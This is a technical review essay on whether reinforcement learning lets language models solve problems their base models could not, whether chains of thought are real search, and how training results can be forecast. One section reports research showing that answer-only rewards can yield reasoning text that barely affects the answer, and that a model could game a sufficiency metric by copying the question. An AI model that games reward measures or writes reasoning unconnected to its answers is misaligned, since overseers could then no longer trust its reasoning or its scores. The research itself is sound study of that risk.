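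Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck. Yue and colleagues examined two models, CodeR1-Zero and DeepCoder-14B. CodeR1-Zero's developers started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained it for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. DeepCoder-14B started from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On 279 recent LiveCodeBench problems, both models' curves followed the same pattern as in mathematics. CodeR1-Zero's curves also followed it on two sets of simpler programming tasks.

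On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, CodeR1-Zero's starting model solved 23. After training, CodeR1-Zero solved 19 of those and one that the starting model had not.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

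| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled accuracy on unseen problems and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps added only 3.2 points of accuracy on unseen problems and lowered coverage by 4.4 points, or about 36 of the 821 problems. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the training set about 29 times, so much of the later drop in coverage may come from training too long on too few problems.

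The early results also show that base models do not always win at large k. On MATH500, the model after 150 training steps still scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256, with 97.2% against 96.2%. Five other training algorithms, run on the same problems, produced models whose pass@256 on the unseen problems was within about two points of the base model's, and three of these models scored marginally higher than it.

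### Are the trained model's solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues go beyond the curves and claim that all the reasoning paths of the trained model already exist in the base model. For this they use perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model. For a response of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ))

where P(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token t after the preceding text. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. The base model found the trained model's responses about as predictable as the most predictable of its own.

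The perplexity comparison is weak evidence about any single decisive step, because it used only two AIME problems and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response. If one token in a response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%. A solution could therefore have ordinary perplexity under the base model and still depend on one idea that the base model almost never generates.

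Their comparison with imitation is more informative. A Qwen model that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on R1's solutions scored clearly higher than its own base model at every k they tested, so the test can detect when training lets a model solve problems its base model could not. The result also fits NVIDIA's olympiad project, where imitating a stronger model brought most of the improvement.

### Do lucky answers explain the crossing?

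In mathematics, a checker usually tests only the final answer. If a base model reaches the right number through faulty reasoning in 0.5% of its attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why base models appear to catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning.

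One study counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also valid, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. By this measure, DAPO-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024. DAPO-32B was one of the models that fell behind their base models on AIME 2024 when Yue and colleagues checked only final answers, so the choice of measure seems to matter a great deal.

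The judge can also make mistakes, and a large k gives it more chances to approve a faulty solution. If it approves one in twenty of those faulty solutions, the chance that 1,024 attempts include an approved one is still about 23%. It could also wrongly reject terse but valid solutions, which might disadvantage a base model. Wen and colleagues report that manual checks supported the judge's reliability.

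Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked solutions by hand. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one valid solution. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems whose answers looked easy to guess, and the curves still crossed. Among the hardest remaining problems that the base model solved, it had a valid solution to five of six, excluding one unclear case. The trained model had valid solutions to four of six. These samples are small and come from 7-billion-parameter models, so they don't directly contradict the DAPO-32B result.

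Guessing can't explain the crossing in programming, but the programming results also conflict. Wen and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that tested Codex, who found that their trained model kept its advantage on a later version of LiveCodeBench. The outcome may depend on the training run as much as on the kind of problem.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why training favours valid reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Let c be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, α the chance that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. In a large group, GRPO gives an attempt with valid reasoning an average advantage of

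(1 − c)(α − β)/σ

and one with faulty reasoning an average of −c(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, these are about +1.46 and −0.36, so valid reasoning becomes more common. But the theorem needs some valid attempts to begin with. If c is zero, there is nothing to reinforce, and the theorem can't say where a first valid solution would come from.

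### Longer training, and the value of being reliable

Another objection is that the trained models in these comparisons had too little training on too narrow a range of tasks. *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, suggests that earlier experiments may have stayed within a single domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's training extended what a model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model did poorly. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss of coverage. Prolonged training may therefore extend what a model can solve on some tasks and narrow it on others.

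The experiments by Yue and colleagues don't settle whether the trained model would eventually beat the base model with more training. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still came out ahead. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its output was as varied as the base model's, also closed only part of the gap.

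The crossing may not matter much to someone who uses the model. In the example with ten problems, the base model needs eight attempts and a perfect verifier to do better than the trained model's single answer. Without a verifier, its pass@64 of 99.9% is of little use. The crossing matters more for forecasting, because if training only makes existing solutions more frequent, it stops helping once the model reliably solves every problem it could already solve occasionally. Even under that limit, the trained models had a lot left to gain, since their pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

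### Partial credit on problems the base model never solves

Both camps accept that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails, because every advantage is zero. They disagree about how often training can get around this. GRPO may still be able to learn from a problem the model failed in 256 attempts, since the model's success rate could be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, 17% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success, but at 0.01%, only about one group in 600 would.

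Sun and colleagues looked for problems that were out of the base model's reach. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model instead writes the factory as a program in a language the researchers invented. One kind of instruction removes a colour from the front of the tape and branches on it, and another adds a colour to the end. In the main experiment, the program had to accept exactly those robots whose tape contained a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

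Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for passing every test, made no progress. The researchers then tried these steps:

1. They rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no program passing everything.
2. From a checkpoint of this warm-up, they switched to the all-or-nothing reward.
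3. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed all the tests.
4. The success rate then jumped, and the model ended up solving essentially all of the 100 test problems.

Partial credit alone probably couldn't train the model to write complete solutions, because a program can earn much of that credit without solving the problem. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct. But the warm-up made complete solutions frequent enough for the stricter reward to work. Each step included 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.5% would produce about four correct programs per step.

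This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that reinforcement learning can let a model solve problems its base model could not, because nobody showed the model a solution. The base model failed in all 12,800 attempts on the 100 test problems, which puts its average success rate below about 0.023% with 95% confidence. Even at that rate, the model would have produced a correct program only about once every six training steps.

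The strategy may not have been entirely new to the model. The prompt explained the language, and recognising a sequence in a stream of symbols is a standard exercise in computer science, so the model may have learned to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language. The method did not solve a harder family of Manufactoria problems. Partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

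Sun and colleagues also tried to make the jump happen sooner. Adding as many as three earlier successful solutions to the rollouts for the same problem did so, but the model then improved more slowly. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also brought the jump sooner, but made training less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even after being shown the failure.

### Why the choice of easier problems matters

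Instead of giving partial credit, a developer can use a curriculum that starts with problems the model sometimes solves and moves on to harder ones. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on the sequence problems.

One intermediate task was to write programs that recognise patterns of colours, and after practising it the model mastered nearly all of the sequence problems. The other was to treat the colours as binary digits and compare the resulting number with a threshold, and after practising that, the model's success on the sequence problems stayed low. Intermediate practice evidently has to teach something that the final task needs, and for a hard problem, perhaps nobody knows what that is.

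*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines a curriculum with help from a stronger model. The researchers sample each training problem up to 256 times to see how hard it is for the current model. A teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the current model can solve, and the researchers fine-tune the model on these solutions. They then apply GRPO to a mix of solvable and unsolved problems. They repeat the cycle three times.

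The experiments covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, the proposed method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of plain reinforcement learning varied widely between models. It raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B by 4.7 to 24.4 points, depending on the benchmark, and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 10.0 to 18.2 points.

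Counting each problem once per model, the base models left 538 unsolved, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The curriculum models left 350 unsolved, including 38 that the base models had solved. The count of 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is doubtful, because the model's reported pass@256 scores imply only 53. The other four curriculum models solved 173 of the 452 problems that their base models had left unsolved.

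The models' low scores before training are a more serious reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored only 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, yet Wen and colleagues relied on this model to judge mathematical reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7%, about half of the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured. The prompt may have suited these models badly, or many answers may have been cut short, as Cai and colleagues don't state a length limit. Some of the gain could then come from learning to finish and present an answer.

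The training also involved more than reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues prompted the teacher to check its work halfway through and to explore another method, so its solutions demonstrated habits that Gandhi and colleagues had found to help later training. Cai and colleagues don't report results for the teacher's solutions alone, or for the curriculum without the teacher. Their result shows that a few dozen examples combined with reinforcement learning can let a model solve problems its base model could not, but not how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

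### Building long solutions from short steps

A model can also become able to solve new problems without being rewarded for solving them, if it gets better at the individual steps, because small gains multiply over a chain of steps. Raising the success rate per step from 60% to 70% makes a model about 22 times as likely to complete a chain of 20 independent steps, with the probability rising from 0.004% to 0.08%. That is still low, but it could be enough for training on the whole chain to begin.

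Wang and colleagues trained models on single algebraic operations and tested them on longer chains. After 100 training steps, the models solved 22.6% of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, where solving a problem meant succeeding in at least one of eight attempts. On the problems they solved, their average success rate was about 60%.

Whether these problems were beyond the base model depends on k, the number of attempts it gets. In the study's example, a model that solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues would then count the problem as within reach, while Wang and colleagues count it as a new capability. They disagree about the threshold for calling a problem solvable, not about the probabilities.

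Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six skills separately, such as handling gravity or a rotating container. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these skills in ways it had not practised, compared with almost none before training. They suggest this worked because a program can join two modules without a new idea. The trained model still solved almost none of the problems that called for a different insight, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat exactly.

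These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine parts it can already write into a check of a fast program against a slow one. They give less reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce a strategy whose central idea is missing from everything the model can do.

### Small models and frontier training

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and the positive results from Sun, Wang and Cai come from models with 12 billion or fewer. Wen and colleagues note that most research of this kind stops at 32 billion because reinforcement learning is expensive. Frontier developers train larger models for longer, on more kinds of tasks, and let them use tools during training. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might overcome the limit they found through larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment.

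OpenAI's olympiad results are indirect evidence at a larger scale, since o3 must have solved subtasks that o1-ioi missed in all of its 10,000 submissions per problem. But o1-ioi was itself a trained model, not a base model. The two may also have differed in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

A direct test at this scale requires access to the model from before reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't provide that for o3, but DeepSeek-AI has published both R1-Zero and its base model, each with 671 billion parameters. With 1,024 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems and 10,000 tokens per attempt, each model would generate about 300 million tokens, compared with the 7.3 billion GenCluster used just to write its programs for one olympiad.

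## Is what a reasoning model does really search?

A chain of thought can look like search because the model tries an approach, abandons it and tries another. Most studies have found chains of thought less systematic than a search algorithm. Reasoning models skip branches and repeat failed attempts, and in one board game their moves hardly depended on the deeper lookahead in their chains of thought. But reinforcement learning has improved a search procedure that a small model had learned by imitation, and it has produced planning inside a game-playing network with no built-in planning algorithm.

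### What counts as search

In the strict sense, search needs states, moves between them, a way to judge states, and a rule for choosing which state to expand next or return to. When a scaffold runs a tree search, people have written that rule into it.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses a broader definition, which treats reasoning as a search process that goes from a starting point to a goal through intermediate states. A chain of thought that goes straight to the answer without considering alternatives could count as search under that definition, but not under the strict one.

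A small example from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) shows what the strict definition requires. In this Countdown puzzle, the player has to make 10 using 2, 3 and 5 once each. A state is the list of numbers still available, and a move replaces two of them with the result of an operation. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another. If a chain of thought carried it out, it would contain these steps:

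1. Start from [2, 3, 5]. Multiply 2 by 5, which leaves [3, 10].
2. Try 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7. Neither is 10.
3. Return to [2, 3, 5]. Multiply 2 by 3, which leaves [5, 6].
4. Try 5 + 6 = 11 and 6 − 5 = 1. Neither is 10.
5. Return to [2, 3, 5]. Add 2 and 3, which leaves [5, 5].
6. Try 5 + 5 = 10, which solves the puzzle.

A chain of thought that only lists attempts might contain 2 × 5 + 3 = 13, 3 × 5 − 2 = 13, 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, and finally 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. It reaches the same answer in fewer steps, but no rule determines which attempt comes next, and the text doesn't record what is left to try.

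The difference matters more if the target is 12, which these three numbers can't make. A complete depth-first search proves there is no solution by trying every branch, while a list of failed attempts leaves open whether the next one would succeed.

A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model searched properly. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) checks both the answer and the search. In its puzzles, the model must find a series of conversions that turns one set of resources into another. A program replays every step of the written search and separately carries out the final plan. The strictest score requires both the search and the plan to be valid.

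### Small models that learn to search in writing

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a 250-million-parameter language model from scratch on 500,000 Countdown searches written out as text, including the dead ends. Twelve hand-written strategies produced the searches, only about 57% of which reached the target. The model solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers, compared with 25.73% for a model trained only on the shortest route to each solution.

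The searching model didn't simply copy one of the strategies, since the states it visited matched none of them closely. Further training that favoured correct answers let it solve 36% of a set of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the hand-written strategies could solve.

Comparing a model that searches with one that writes a single solution favours the searching model, because it can try many possibilities in one long text. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained one small model on written depth-first searches and another on correct solutions alone, then compared the two at equal test-time compute. The second model could sample many solutions, which were checked by a perfect verifier.

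The parallel samples did better than the written search on Countdown but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three moves, while their Sudoku puzzles have about 60 empty cells. If a model filled each cell correctly 95% of the time, it would get the whole puzzle right less than 5% of the time, so being able to go back helps much more than it does in Countdown.

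Imitation also held the searching model back on Countdown. On problems where the original algorithm explored many dead ends, the model tended to explore many too, and making it larger didn't help. The model trained on correct solutions needed fewer than ten samples for most of the problems it solved. When the researchers shortened the written searches by leaving out one intermediate step, the searching model did about as well as parallel sampling. Writing out every step had apparently kept it from doing some of the computation internally.

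GRPO raised the searching model's accuracy to nearly 70%, compared with 57% for the depth-first search it had learned to copy, although the researchers trained it on the same problems as before. For a given number of wrong turns, the model also solved a different set of problems from the algorithm, which suggests that its strategy had changed. GRPO made the model trained on correct solutions more accurate on a single attempt, but that model gained less from repeated sampling, as in the pass@k comparisons between trained models and their base models.

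This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a search strategy in the strict sense, because the states and the returns to earlier states appear in the text. But the researchers had already taught the model to search by example, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can create such a strategy.

### Where large reasoning models stop being systematic

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) tested whether large reasoning models search systematically without such examples. It calls an exploration systematic if every move is allowed, it reaches a solution, and it contains no unnecessary steps. Requiring a solution is too strict when none exists, because a complete search showing that 2, 3 and 5 can't make 12 would not count as systematic.

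They tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, on tasks with a known solution procedure. In one task, the model had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B, an open model, kept returning to the same two failed ideas until it ran out of tokens. Other models skipped parts of the search, returned to the wrong earlier state or used numbers that were no longer available.

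Lu and colleagues asked six models for every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items, to measure how much of a search the models completed. The list 1, 1, 2, for example, has three orderings. As the number of orderings grew, all six models eventually found a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined sooner. Some of the decline may come from the difficulty of writing longer answers without omissions.

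They also give a formula for how skipped branches affect success. In a tree of depth d with m solutions, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

where q is the chance that the model keeps the branch it needs at each decision. With q = 95% and ten solutions, success is almost certain at depth 10, but its probability is 57% at depth 50 and 6% at depth 100. A model can therefore seem systematic on shallow problems and fail on deep ones. The formula treats the solutions as independent, so it is too optimistic if several of them lie on the same branch.

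Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues varied depth directly in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025). They gave models a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to tell which first step is right. Breadth-first search explores all the points one link away, then all those two links away, and so on.

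On the hard problems of an older benchmark, which have an average lookahead below about 1.8, R1 solved 96% and o3-mini 99%. On new graphs with lookaheads of up to 800, both models' accuracy fell abruptly to zero, and it fell at smaller lookaheads when the graph had more starting branches. The researchers tested o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it was right 10% of the time with two starting branches and never with more. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, so their drop can't be explained by running out of tokens, a disputed explanation for the failures in *The Illusion of Thinking*.

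Many of these failures seem to come from misreading the graph, which a better rule for choosing the next state wouldn't fix. Accuracy also fell on long chains in which every point had only one onward link, so there was nothing to search. When the prompt listed those links in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of R1's chains of thought that wrongly concluded there was no path. In 15, the model overlooked a link partway along, and in 5 it overlooked one of the links from the starting point. It then usually continued correctly down the wrong branch.

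These tests required models to search in their chain of thought. A model that can run code could instead solve the graph problems with a short breadth-first search program. In the brute-force check that OpenAI describes in o3, the search also happens in a slow program rather than in the chain of thought.

### Do the written steps determine the answer?

Even a well-organised search in the text may have little effect on the model's final choice. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which two players try to get four in a row on a 4 × 9 board. They used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 chains of thought from 14 models into search trees containing every move explicitly considered in the text.

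Models that wrote larger trees won more often. Likewise, gpt-oss-120b wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium effort. But the number of candidate first moves predicted a model's win rate, and adding the depth of its lookahead did not improve the prediction. On average, the models looked 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people.

The researchers then tried to predict each move in two ways. The deep method scored the positions at the ends of the tree and worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose the best reply. The shallow method scored only the position immediately after each candidate move, and it predicted moves better for every model they analysed. When the two methods disagreed and one was right, the shallow method was right in 1,236 cases and the deep method in 512.

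To test cause and effect, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the text from three models' chains of thought and had each model choose again:

| Text left out | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0–2.1% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the main rejected move | 0–1.2% |
| Final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

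The written analysis of the chosen move clearly matters, but the deeper lookahead barely does. This may be because a shallow paragraph can contain a conclusion from deeper analysis, such as a remark that a move is safe, so that deleting the analysis leaves its result in place. The shallow method's better predictions are separate evidence against that explanation. However, the study covers only one game and excludes models whose developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

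Reinforcement learning may be partly responsible for text that has little effect, because it rewards the answer regardless of how the model reached it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examine this with two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, shows how much the answer depends on the written text. The researchers cut a chain of T tokens after its first k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it gave after the full chain. They then compute

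CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model would have given the same answer before writing anything, CIR is close to zero.

Sufficiency of Reasoning, or SR, measures whether the reasoning chain is complete enough for someone else to follow. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't.

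Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, with a reward based only on the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. They also trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended up low, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, it was about 18 points less accurate. The model therefore seems to have ignored its reasoning mainly on tasks where it didn't need it. On Countdown, where a solution usually takes several trials, CIR rose.

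One remedy was to fine-tune the model on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning. The researchers tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, using reasoning from o3-mini as the examples, with the final answers left out. With 64 examples, CIR rose to about 0.4 by the end of training, compared with about 0.05 without examples. Accuracy was about 30% without examples and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

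The other remedy, which needs no examples, is to add CIR or SR to the reward. This raised both measures while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tested a stricter version of SR that removes any restatement of the question, and that score improved too. But the extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right.

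Even a high CIR doesn't fully establish that the meaning of the words matters, because cutting the text short also removes computation. Replacing the text with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate the two effects.

### Planning that emerged from reward alone

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

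In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play a game, without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of how the game works. The network has three layers that store information in a grid, and it runs through them three times before each move. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99% of new levels from the standard set, compared with 84% for an earlier agent built to simulate future moves.

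The network also solved considerably more levels when Guez and colleagues gave it extra time to compute before its first move. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the extra time helped most on levels with longer solutions. Without it, on some levels, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could make the rest of the level impossible.

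Good play and better results with more time could still come from complicated rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside such a network. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal values to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network was representing its own future moves.

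The predicted moves formed routes across the board from boxes to targets. As the network computed, it extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues report that by altering the internal values that represented the plan, they could make the agent form and carry out a plan they had chosen. The plans appeared at the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra compute.

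They compare the process to a search that works from both ends in parallel. The process has moves and a way to reject bad routes, but the network seems to revise a whole plan instead of returning to stored states, so "planning" is a safer description than "search" in the strict sense. The agent learned to play without a pretrained base model or worked examples, which makes its planning emergent in a stronger sense than anything OpenAI has shown for o3. Its designers did, however, choose a network that repeats its computation before each move.

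DeepMind gave AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go, the rules of each game and wrote the Monte Carlo tree search that decides which positions to explore. Reinforcement learning trained the network that suggests moves and judges positions. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learns its own model of the game but, as Bush and colleagues explain, still plans with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that learned judgement can make a hand-designed search very strong, but not that reinforcement learning can invent the search.

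### What carries over to language models

The Sokoban results show that rewarding success can be enough to produce planning, but not that it has done so in any language model. The Sokoban network was trained on one game with fixed rules for up to a billion steps, and its grid of internal values matches the squares of the board. A language model is first trained on text that includes many descriptions of planning, so it may have learned to write such descriptions without using them to choose its answer.

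The two kinds of network also differ in how much search they can do internally. The Sokoban network can run through the same layers again before it moves. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers per token, so a language model must spread a deep search over many tokens. The four-in-a-row experiments suggest that it may not use everything it writes.

In latent reasoning, some experimental models pass internal vectors from one step to the next instead of writing out every step. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares these vectors with the frontier of a graph search, the set of points reachable in exactly a given number of steps. It uses problems that need 3 to 12 steps and concludes that latent reasoning discovers a recurrent search algorithm. A match between the vectors and the frontier would only be a correlation. A stronger test would be to change the vectors and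 check whether the answer changes accordingly, as in the Sokoban work.

It is unclear whether any leading model of 2026 reasons without text. The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* appeared beneath a headline about security concerns over a technique in OpenAI's Astra model. The headline doesn't identify the technique, so it is not evidence that Astra reasons this way. If a leading model did reason without text, studies that reconstruct search trees from the chain of thought would miss part of its search.

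## What can be predicted about a reasoning model from its compute and its training?

Researchers can forecast a reasoning model's performance under narrow conditions. They have predicted the score of a reinforcement learning run at twice the compute used so far, on problems like those in its training. The method the model will use is harder to predict, because the reward depends only on whether the result passes, so the model can learn any method that produces passing results.

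### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

Attempting every problem in a benchmark 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to forecast coverage from 100 attempts at each. Schaeffer and colleagues' method estimates how success rates are spread across the problems. It depends mostly on success rates near zero, which are the hardest to estimate from a small sample.

Suppose a model gets 100 attempts at each of 100 problems and never solves 20 of them. If its success rate on each of those 20 is 0.1%, then 10,000 attempts at each will almost certainly solve them all, and coverage will reach 100%. If the rate is 0.001%, the same number of attempts will solve about two of them, and coverage will reach 82%. If the rate is zero, coverage will stay at 80%. The first 100 attempts hardly distinguish these cases, because even a problem with a 0.1% success rate has a 90% chance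 of going unsolved in 100 attempts. The forecast therefore depends on an assumption about how success rates are distributed near zero, and it can be badly wrong if that assumption is wrong.

Training also changes these rare successes in ways that single-attempt accuracy doesn't show. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, which the base Qwen model rarely solved, training raised Qwen's single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2024, Qwen's single-attempt accuracy also rose, but its coverage fell. On AIME 2025, the same training moved the two models' coverage in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction in which its coverage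 changed on CodeContests.

These calculations assume separate attempts. No equally simple formula exists for one long chain of thought or one long agent run. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a flexible curve to existing data and reports that it accurately extrapolates the error rate on a mathematics contest as the chain of thought gets longer. One example is weak evidence that the method works generally. AISI still lists it as an open question whether performance at high compute budgets can be predicted from runs at low ones.

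Experts' intuitions have not been reliable predictors. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls the first results on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning engineering tasks. The team considered the tasks far too hard for models such as o1-preview and expected the performance curves to flatten quickly, but the curves kept rising as more data came in.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget. An agent with a week might use the first day to prepare, so its score after one day would understate what it could do with a one-day limit. A curve taken from a single long run may therefore differ from one made by running the agent separately at each budget. METR doesn't know how large the difference is in practice.

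### Fitted curves for reinforcement learning compute

Forecasts of what more training will do have had a more thorough test. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how accuracy grows during reinforcement learning. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

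Here R(C) is accuracy after compute C, R₀ is accuracy at the start, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1.7, the value from the largest run, the model has made 76% of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 98% at ten times.

To check the forecasts, the researchers held back 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each one. They fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training, leaving out the unstable beginning, and then let the run continue to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and accuracy levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they left out more of the early data,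 the power law's prediction dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. They also fitted an S-curve to 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's training, and the forecast matched the results up to 45,000.

This is a real forecast, but the held-back problems in its main check came from the same collection as the training problems, so the check doesn't measure transfer to a different kind of task. It also covers only a doubling of compute for one model and nearly a tripling for the other, whereas Khatri and colleagues put the increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold.

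The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. This helps because separate programs generate the attempts and update the model, and they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small discrepancies can seriously disrupt it. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A fitted ceiling therefore applies to a particular recipe, and reinforcement learning with a different recipe may teach the same model more. The recipe that performs best early on may not be the best one for a long run.

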